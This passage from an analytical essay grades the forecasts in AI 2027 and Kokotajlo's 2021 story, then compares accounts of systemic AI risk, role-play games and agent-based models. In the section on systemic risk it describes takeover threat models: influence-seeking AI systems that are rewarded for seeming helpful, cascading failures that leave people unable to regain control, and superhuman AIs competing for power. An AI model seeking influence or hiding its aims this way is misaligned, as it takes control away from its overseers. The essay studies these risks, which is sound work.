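The share of predictions that were clearly right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. A decline is expected when each year of a story builds on guesses about the year before. The grader also scored each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, so that obvious predictions would earn little credit. Every prediction that clearly failed scored at least 3.

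The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo had written that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 and that the number of chatbot users would grow more slowly. The grader listed this among the worst misses, but a reader commented that it was "completely on the money".

The technical predictions did best. Kokotajlo expected language models to write "notes to self" before answering, and later to work in "bureaucracies", in which one model calls another and a third reviews the result. Developers now call these chain of thought and agent frameworks. In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

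He did worse on factories and politics. He thought new chip factories would end the chip shortage by 2024, but most of them were late and the shortage got worse. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives by 2026, and told Collier that he had basically got this wrong. He was too cautious about chatbots, expecting hundreds of millions of people to talk to them regularly in 2026, when the real number is over a billion.

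### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

The team behind *AI 2027* published its first grades in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace-of-progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. A simple way to calculate it is to divide the change that happened by the change predicted for the same period:

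pace = actual change / predicted change.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points instead of 13, or about 19% of the predicted pace. By the end of the year the best score was still only about 81%.

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current income projected over a full year, reached about $20 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it was about $5.5 billion a year earlier, so revenue grew about 3.6-fold, compared with 3.3-fold in the scenario. Measured by logarithms, which suit a quantity that grows by multiplying, revenue grew about 1.1 times as fast as in the scenario.

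For some items it is easier to compare times. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company's value reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until around October. The increase took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

Overall, the team put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how they combined the predictions. They averaged within each category first, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not count seven times. This was sensible, and it lowered the result because computing power was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

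Some items could have received very different grades. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of programming task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length grew 1.04 times as fast as in the team's April 2025 forecasting model. But the team had also published an erroneous graph of the forecast, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as the line on that graph.

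The estimates of how much AI speeds up research on AI software had a different problem, because they were graded from a starting point that the team had since lowered. After the team published the scenario, a METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The team then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. AI therefore appeared to have made almost no progress, although it had become more useful during 2025. The AI Futures Project commented that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

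Dividing the scenario's timeline by the multiplier also gives a new forecast. In the scenario, coding is automated about 1.75 years after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 2.7 years (1.75/0.65), until the end of 2027. Superintelligence would arrive by mid-2029 instead of the end of 2027. The team thought even this forecast was slightly too early, because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future.

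In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, coding automation would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the rise may come from the team's decision to drop its old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, which removed the poor SWE-bench result from the average. Leaving out expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but they should be included when judging how good the original forecast was.

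The method also assumes that events follow the scenario's path, only faster or slower, so a forecaster can treat almost any miss as a delay. Kokotajlo includes a step for checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but the team did not specify beforehand what would count as veering off.

Some of the events that the team graded in words have differed from the scenario. In the scenario, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team put the real lead in February at two months at most. In the section on mid-2026, the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects, but nothing like this seemed to have happened by August. The team's largest numerical error was expecting far more public concern about AI than its chosen survey recorded. Its estimate of the gap between the two countries was more accurate. It had put China's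 best models about six months behind, and a later analysis found that they were seven months behind.

### The estimate of November 2026

The comparison became more favourable to the scenario in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

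Lifland and his co-authors calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. The figure covers only this speed-up, and not China, public concern or the other items that were behind in August, so it does not show that events as a whole were five months ahead of the scenario.

The team's own forecasting model also performed poorly here. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of its three versions, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. The 2025 story was closer on this point than the more sophisticated model the team built later.

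Other people can't check the estimate properly. To avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### How the authors changed their minds

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have changed their own forecasts considerably. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027*. Both moved their medians later during 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland was responding to corrections in the team's forecasting model and to the METR trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

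In 2026 they reversed direction. The table gives their medians for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the first change. The length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as the team had previously estimated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

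In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Lifland had expected an easier milestone, the automated coder, in 2030. He was very uncertain about that date, however, and gave an 80% chance that the milestone would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

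Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, and the team has published its changes in both directions. But a reader who judged the unchanged scenario by its authors' latest views would have thought 2027 much too early in January and about right in November.

Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but thinks the team read too much into them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the METR report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but not that automated researchers would soon produce superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept the first claim and doubt the second, because AI may need data from other fields that it cannot collect quickly. The report therefore does not resolve their main disagreement with people who expect it sooner.

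### Outside graders

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed the most cautious of the forecasts published with *AI 2027*. In April 2026 it found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and events, and moved its forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

The best parallel in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is about hacking. In the scenario, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program and browse the web. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, and attributed this to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

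Another parallel is much looser. In the scenario, the leading AI company dismisses or sidelines "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. In 2026, the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused some of his department's terms, and a judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both, but the events differ in who acted, against whom and when. A grader who accepts matches like this will find many, and FutureSearch admits it can't measure how many details of a story were right.

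Another observer kept a running list of 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. In April 2026, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead, 10 were on track, 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. The first three groups make up 27 of the 53, or 51%. Excluding the predictions that were not yet testable raises this to 61%, and excluding the emerging ones as well raises it to 87%. Readers therefore need to know which predictions a grader left out to interpret a success rate.

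Graders have also disagreed about how closely events have kept pace with the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, estimated that events were only about one month behind and judged the predictions for mid-2025 largely correct. The scenario's own authors were stricter a few months later, so self-grading has not always been more lenient. However, they chose the predictions, the measures and the method of averaging, and an outside panel might have chosen differently.

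All of these scores are harder to interpret because some predictions were easy to get right. The scenario describes developers training a model first to predict text and then to follow a written list of rules, but the team noted in its grading that this was already true at publication. Other predictions are hard to prove wrong. The scenario predicted that 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team left the grade open because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and Grok's behaviour was partly prompted.

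### Did writing a story help?

A fair test would compare the scenario with forecasts by people who had not written one. The closest available comparison is a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reported the results:

| Question | Latest figure given to forecasters | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
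|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey and the scenario overestimated both public concern and progress on SWE-bench. The scenario did much better on revenue. Its figure for OpenAI was only about 10% too low, while the survey's median for the three companies was little more than half the real figure. But the survey gave its forecasters an old starting figure, from August 2024, and the scenario drew on several more months of information. There is no sign here that telling a story made the numbers consistently better or worse.

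The scenario may also have succeeded partly because it was optimistic about technology. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on political questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Someone who expected fast progress would therefore have done well over this period without writing a scenario.

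*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay from June 2024, supports this explanation. It argued, mainly from trends, that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. A scorecard at the two-year mark rated three of its eight predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The predictions on track concerned models' performance at office work, progress in computing power and algorithms, and investment. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade. By mid-2026 the best of them were only about three to six months behind the leading companies' models.

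That list of eight leaves out revenue, which the same grader considered well behind Aschenbrenner's figure of $100 billion a year. The verdict on freely available models also depends on how broadly his prediction is read. He was right if he meant only that the very best models would remain private. The grader read the prediction more broadly because the essay's advice on keeping AI secrets from China relies on the broader claim.

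Kokotajlo told Collier that stories complement ordinary forecasting and sometimes raise questions nobody had asked, an argument that does not depend on stories producing more accurate forecasts. He thought about what chatbots would be trained to say about their own feelings only because he had reached that point in his 2021 story. To test whether stories also improve accuracy, researchers could give a group of forecasters the same information and questions, and have a random half write a scenario first.

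### What early success says about the ending

The two endings of *AI 2027* follow the same events up to the committee's vote in late 2027, so correct predictions about revenue or hacking in 2026 don't show which ending is more likely.

Accurate early predictions can still make both of a scenario's endings more likely. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, and a 20% chance that this would lead to a takeover. The chance of a takeover by this route is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If the early predictions prove accurate and the reader raises the first figure to 60%, the chance of a takeover doubles to 12%. But the 20% remains a guess, because the graded predictions provide no evidence about it.

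Kokotajlo also expects the later part to be harder to predict. The 2021 story followed AI from text prediction to chatbots and agents. *AI 2027* covers less time but more changes in technology, including new kinds of AI architecture and an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's record with the 2021 story may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of *AI 2027*.

### Fixing the questions beforehand

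Many of these disputes would disappear if scenario writers recorded their questions, deadlines and probabilities in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this on a small scale. For each of five areas, such as mathematics and game design, it lists one task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that it gives a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten forecasts are too few for a firm judgement, because even if 80% is exactly right and the tasks are unrelated, AI would manage all five easier ones about a third of the time.

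The author could turn "China wakes up", the theme of the scenario's mid-2026 section, into a question such as "Will the Chinese government order at least two of its five largest AI companies to merge their research by 31 December 2026?" The author would also give a probability and name the source that decides the answer. The maintainer of the *Situational Awareness* scorecard set a similar test for one verdict, and will reopen the question of freely available models if they fall more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

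Authors also need to choose questions that matter. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed conditional trees for this purpose. Experts suggest near-term events that would change their minds about a distant outcome, and arrange them in branches. Forecasters then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and considers two questions about 2027:

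| Question | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a leading company's AI do almost all its research without people? | 25% | 44% | 12% | 12 points |
| Will a model score above 95% on a certain programming test? | 67% | 21% | 18% | 1.3 points |

The first question is much more worth asking because its answer would change the forecaster's estimate by about nine times as much on average. For each question, the estimates after the two possible answers average out to the original 20%.

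The tree then continues from each answer. If AI takes over the research, the next question might be whether outside testers catch it hiding its aims by the end of 2028. If it doesn't, a better question might be whether computing power or data is in short supply. *AI 2027* follows a single path until its vote, so covering the other branches required publishing separate forecasts. A tree includes those branches from the start, so if events follow an unexpected one, the forecaster has already given a probability there that others can check.

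## Which methods can show harm that no single AI system causes?

The paperclip maximiser, a machine with one goal, causes harm on its own, as do Skynet in the *Terminator* films and Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. No single participant causes a bank run, an arms race or a traffic jam. If AI causes harm in a similar way, a story about one machine won't show it.

### Why one machine is usually at the centre

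Thought experiments work by leaving things out. With one agent and one goal, a reader can deduce what the agent has reason to do. With two agents, the best choice for each depends on what the other does, and with ten, the reader may need mathematics or a computer to work out those choices. Bostrom needed only one agent to argue that high intelligence does not guarantee good aims.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also suggests a historical reason. People who worried about a sudden AI catastrophe mostly had reinforcement learning in mind. Its standard model has one agent acting on an environment, which includes other companies and governments. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks only a single decisive event can count as an existential catastrophe. Anyone looking for such an event will tend to overlook a slow decline.

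Storytellers tend to focus on individual characters because audiences like to follow a person who wants something and an opponent who stands in the way. Forster's *The Machine Stops* has no villain, but it still tells its story through a mother and her son. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that people who write about AI risk also rely on a default "cast" of agents. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he asks them to look for processes that would continue regardless of which agents filled the roles.

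### Ten firms

Suppose ten banks each decide whether to let an AI system approve their loans. A bank that does so gains 3, because the system is faster and cheaper than its staff. But it also imposes a cost of 1 on each of the ten banks, itself included, because similar systems make similar mistakes, which makes a crash more likely.

If only one bank hands over the decision, it gets 3 − 1 = 2. If k other banks have already done so, a bank that holds out gets −k, and a bank that joins them gets 3 − (k + 1), or 2 − k. Joining is therefore always better by 2.

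| Other banks using AI | Result for a bank that holds out | Result for a bank that joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

So all ten join, and each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. If none had joined, each would have had 0.

None of the AI systems has disobeyed anyone, and an investigator examining any one bank would find a sensible decision. Forcing one bank to switch off its system would hardly help, because the other nine would each improve only from −7 to −6, and the bank without AI would fall from −7 to −9.

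The harm also depends on the number of banks. If there were only two, both could hand over the decision and still gain 1 each. With three, each would break even, and with four, each would lose 1. A writer who included only two banks to keep the story simple would therefore find no harm.

A charge of more than 2 on every bank that uses AI would solve the problem. An agreement not to use AI would also solve it, but only if someone enforced it, because each bank could gain 2 by breaking it.

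The example shows that well-behaved AI systems and sensible owners can produce a bad result together, but not that real firms face costs and gains like these. Its numbers also stay fixed, whereas in a real economy one firm's choice can change what the others stand to gain later. Four well-known accounts of AI risk focus on this kind of feedback.

### Competition and convenient measurements

Two of the accounts begin with organisations using AI to do their ordinary work better. In the first, *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) points out that AI is best at goals people can measure quickly. A police force can tell within weeks whether reported crimes have fallen, but finding out whether crime itself has fallen is much harder. AI widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that improve the figures. Eventually the police get better figures by hiding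 their failures and discouraging complaints, and companies increase their profits by manipulating customers.

At first, people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the system becomes more complicated, they need AI to do this too, and they judge that AI by another convenient measure. The correction then has the same fault it was meant to fix. People really do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

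The second half of Christiano's account is closer to the treacherous turn. Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence, and these will score well because good scores bring influence. If people give more power to systems that seem helpful, they reward seeming helpful. Many such systems end up in companies, police forces and armies. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few of them to fail, their failures disrupt others, and people can't regain control. This half does involve AI systems with bad aims, but none of them leads the rest.

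In Critch's Production Web scenario, disaster doesn't depend on bad aims at the start. Technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and it soon replaces most managers. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in areas such as construction, materials and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another, and after a few years they need nothing from anyone else. Their former workers receive generous retirement packages and everyone can buy cheap goods, so it is hard to persuade a court that the firms are harming anyone. By the time people agree that they are in danger, they depend too much on the firms to stop them. The firms eventually use up or destroy something people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

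Critch then tells the story again with different characters. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to those with loose ones and have to relax their own. Every version ends the same way, which he compares to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. One of them may wander off, and different people may lead the way, but the group still gets there. In the Production Web, competition leads to the same ending each time because it removes slow producers no matter which firm is ahead.

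Changing the characters is a good way to find out which details matter. But Critch also chose the endings, so repeating the story illustrates what a robust process would be but isn't evidence that this one is robust. That evidence would have to come from real markets. A reviewer who recommends the essay to every student is still unconvinced by one assumption, that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Big firms can remain inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. Another reader thinks the biggest dangers come from AI systems with their own goals, and that the essay distracts people from them.

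Critch applies the same method to war. Two countries build AI systems to detect an attack, and one system malfunctions. In the first version, it retaliates automatically. In the second, it misinforms a team of people who have public instructions to retaliate, and they do. The second version is useful because it shows how a popular safeguard can fail. Keeping a person in charge of the final step achieves little if that person has to do whatever the system recommends.

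### Damage that spreads between institutions

In the ten-bank example, all the harm stays within one industry. The other two accounts describe harm that moves between the economy, politics and other parts of society.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, which one superintelligence causes suddenly, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over many years until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived. Her "perfect storm" example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly.

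Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets that were already unstable collapse, and people riot. Governments can't organise a response, partly because no one believes what they announce, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each of the earlier problems makes the next failure worse. Kasirzadeh also describes a slower loop, in which citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken.

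The scenario still depends on a deliberate act, since someone "orchestrated" the cyberattack, though Kasirzadeh does not specify who. A defender could reasonably answer that a solar storm would have had the same effect, because society's weakness matters more than the trigger. But Kasirzadeh would then have to show that the earlier harms would make society that weak, and the scenario simply assumes most of its 2040 background.

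*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over economies and governments without any AI attack. The paper argues that these institutions serve people partly because they cannot work without them. Companies need people as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse an order. If AI can replace people in all these roles, people lose this influence, even if they can still vote.

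They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need of their citizens' taxes and often pay less attention to what citizens want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position. Culture changes too. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that harms its followers badly enough eventually runs out of followers. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without them.

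These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more workers. An obvious remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This solves the economic problem, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

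Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps even rich, but have little say over what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities.

### Where someone could intervene

| Account | Who acts | What feeds back on what | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
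| Christiano | Companies, police, lawmakers and the AI systems they train | People use AI to correct measures that AI has made unreliable, and reward systems for seeming helpful | Better measures, restrictions on manipulation, less dependence on fragile systems |
| Critch | Competing firms, banks and governments | Automated firms grow faster, which forces others to automate | Less competitive pressure and more cooperation, as well as AI systems that care about people's survival |
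| Kasirzadeh | Many AI systems, their users and governments | Damage to trust, jobs and security makes each new shock harder to absorb | Monitoring in each sector, with shared data and warning thresholds |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Companies, governments and individuals following ordinary incentives | Economic power changes politics and culture, which then favour more automation | Measuring and protecting human influence, limits and taxes on AI, international agreements |

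The accounts disagree about how much it would help to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Christiano presents his two problems as the most important ones if researchers fail at this. Kulveit and colleagues think success would not be enough, because each system could serve its owner perfectly while people as a whole lost influence. The ten banks are in this situation. Christiano's account therefore supports putting more effort into training and testing AI systems, while Kulveit and colleagues' account implies that taxes, voting or competition need to change as well.

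*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about where to act. It turns a story of gradual disempowerment into a flowchart that runs from more capable AI, through widespread use and lost jobs, to people who can't pay for what they need to survive. Much of the protection has to come late in the sequence, from how society introduces AI and supports people who lose their income. A safety test of a single model happens too early to measure either.

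Kasirzadeh wants monitoring to work like financial regulation, in which officials watch for risks building up across many banks. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, because slow harm does not rule out a sudden catastrophe. Her proposal depends on knowing how much accumulated damage is too much, but she leaves the thresholds to later work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, the share of national income that goes to AI and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. They admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

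### The missing last step

Critics often complain that systemic accounts become vague at the point where people die or permanently lose control. Christiano does not explain exactly which systems fail, or how. Kulveit and colleagues spend many pages on how people might lose influence, but far fewer on how this would lead to extinction.

Christiano answers that any precise picture of the catastrophe would be very unlikely to come true. This is a fair reason not to choose one trigger, since a class of stories can be probable even if each story is not, but it is not a reason to be vague about the mechanism. For example, AI systems that have gained a lot of influence would have a lot to lose from a general collapse, so they might police one another. A defender could reply that rivals sometimes seize power at the same time without a joint plan, as many Chinese military commanders did after 1916.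 Which comparison is better depends on what the systems could gain from a collapse, which Christiano does not specify.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world within months. But most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a global collapse would be permanent.

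She also rejects the complaint that her model is too complex to be useful, and says the complexity makes it more realistic than the paperclip maximiser. But someone who can add another feedback loop whenever events contradict the theory will never have to give it up. The measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose could reduce this problem. If AI took over much of the work in an economy for a decade and wages, household spending and the power of voters did not decline, their account would look much less plausible.

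### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing a society that slides towards disaster without a serious fight. He objects that all the feedback in their scenarios makes the danger worse. English textile workers resisted by smashing machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

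Institutions also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers could soften the loss of jobs, and that the Chinese government could slow the spread of AI if it wanted to. These differences make several outcomes more likely than a single worldwide decline. People may react to what they expect AI to do. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of superintelligence could similarly cause unrest before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

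The example of the ten banks can show how much a reaction matters. Suppose that the damage becomes obvious after four banks have started using AI, and a regulator then imposes a fine of 3 on any other bank that joins them. Joining now leaves a bank 1 worse off than holding out, so no more banks join. The four banks with AI have −1 each and the other six have −4 each, which is bad but much better than −7 for everyone. If lobbying by the first four banks delays the fine until eight have joined, those eight end up with −5 each and the other two with −8 each.

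This second possibility is close to Kulveit and colleagues' reply. They do ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and they expect companies to use their growing wealth to keep people from doing so. They also think AI could help governments predict protests and break them up, and that countries which restrain AI may become poorer than those which do not. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. His criticism is therefore strong against the idea of a smooth, quiet decline, but weaker against the prediction that people would lose in the end. The main disagreement is over how quickly institutions react compared with how quickly firms gain political power, and none of these accounts measures this.

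A scenario with dates can make the contest easier to follow. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, drops the assumption in *AI 2027* that one American company is far ahead. In the newer scenario, several companies are close together, and their AI systems have different goals and compete for power. Readers can see how each system's plans depend on the others. However, these systems seek control, unlike the loan software in the ten banks. The same writers also choose every side's moves, whereas in a role-play exercise a different person plays each side.

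### How a role-play exercise works

In Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018, teams play governments and AI companies. In each round, teams decide which AI technologies to develop and which policies to adopt. They can also negotiate with each other, make public promises and take secret actions. The facilitators then work out the results, using dice for some of the uncertain ones, and announce how the world has changed. The next round starts from there, so a team may discover that a rival has broken an agreement or is closer to a powerful AI system than expected.

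This structure suits the study of systemic risk because a race can develop from the players' decisions without anyone scripting it. If two company teams cut their safety testing because each fears falling behind the other, each can explain its choice, and the players can discuss afterwards how they reached a result that none of them wanted.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games over four years and concludes that races to develop AI are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Governments and companies wanted different things, cybersecurity was very important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

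RAND's Day After AGI exercises focus on a single government. The players act as senior American officials who must advise the president during a crisis involving very advanced AI. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, they respond to a wave of cyberattacks before they know whether the attacker is a hostile country, a criminal group or an AI system that no one controls. After the crisis, the players return to the present and discuss what the government should do to prepare. The format comes from RAND's earlier exercises on nuclear weapons.

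RAND's design can show that two departments each expected the other to identify the attacker. It reveals less about how rivals provoke one another, because the actions of foreign governments and AI companies are scripted. Intelligence Rising is better suited to that question because participants play the rivals. *AI 2027* used tabletop exercises to develop its written forecast.

### Can role-play predict real decisions?

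The best evidence comes from ordinary disputes. *Role Thinking* (2011), by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, used nine real conflicts, including a pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between countries over water. Participants read a description of a conflict and predicted which of several decisions the parties had made. The paper compared people who imagined the other side's point of view with groups who acted out the conflict.

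| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Students thinking about each party's role | 33% |
| Experts thinking about each party's role | 31% |
| Groups of students acting out the roles | 60% |

An earlier study by Green (2002) found a similar pattern for six conflicts. Unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, game theorists 37% and role-play 64%. The students in the role-plays had no special knowledge, so their advantage seems to have come from the interaction. People in a role-play respond to each other, while someone thinking about a pay dispute alone has to guess how the union will respond to an offer, how the employer will respond to that, and so on.

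This is encouraging, but nine conflicts are a small sample. The participants also chose from a short list of decisions that included the correct one, whereas the most important development in a game about superintelligence may be one that the designers never thought of. A pay dispute involves familiar motives and ends within months, but players in an AI game have to imagine ten years of changes in technology and politics. Green and Armstrong's results are therefore a good reason to use role-play for questions such as how two governments would react to the theft of an AI model, but they are little help in predicting when such a model will exist.

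### What the designers put in

The rules of a game can also produce its conclusions. In the ten-bank example, a bank that hands over its decision gains 3 and bears 1 of the cost. If the designer had set the gain at 0.9, handing over the decision would have left a bank 0.1 worse off, and no bank would have raced. Players could draw opposite conclusions about AI from the two versions, which differ by only one number.

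Intelligence Rising's stated purposes are to explore possible futures and to make people more aware of catastrophic AI risks. These purposes can conflict, because a game in which nothing goes wrong may be realistic but teaches little about catastrophe. Designers and facilitators therefore have a reason to include dangerous technologies and timely crises. If players then conclude that AI is dangerous, they may only have learned what the designers already believed, so how players respond to a crisis is better evidence than the fact that one occurred.

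The published lessons also come from very few people. An expert in gathering judgements questioned the game's three senior facilitators, who had seen far more games than any player. This structured procedure is better than casual recollection, but the facilitators were recalling games they had helped to run, and dramatic games are easier to remember.

Even a perfect record of 43 games could miss rare events. An outcome with a 5% chance in each game would be absent from all 43 about 11% of the time, since 0.95⁴³ is about 0.11. The games are also not fully independent, because they share rules and facilitators. A team could find out which conclusions depend on the design by having different facilitators run the same starting position many times and changing one rule in half of the games. This would be expensive with human players.

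### Simulating many actors on a computer

A computer can repeat such an experiment thousands of times. In an agent-based model, a programmer gives each simulated person or firm a rule for responding to the others, then runs the model to see what happens. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple case in which people join a riot once enough others have joined.

The same idea works for ten banks that differ in how cautious they are. Suppose the first bank adopts AI whatever the others do, the second adopts it once one bank has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten adopt it. But if the second bank is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, as the third does, the first bank adopts AI and no one follows, although the other nine banks are unchanged. A writer who described the average bank would miss this, and a role-play with only four teams might not show it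 either.

Researchers on AI catastrophe rarely use such models, largely because they do not know what rules to give them. Economists can compare a simulated market with real prices, but no one has data on how governments behave when a rival is about to build a superintelligence. A precise result from invented rules can easily look more reliable than it is. Kasirzadeh wants simulations of how AI-related harms build up, but acknowledges that checking them against history and controlled experiments is a major challenge.

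Simulated agents can also learn their own behaviour. Critch notes that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning already study how alliances form and how groups use up a shared resource, but that few of them work on AI catastrophe. With learning, the programmer doesn't have to write a rule for every agent, but still has to choose what each one is rewarded for.

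## Do stories change what people believe and do about AI risk?

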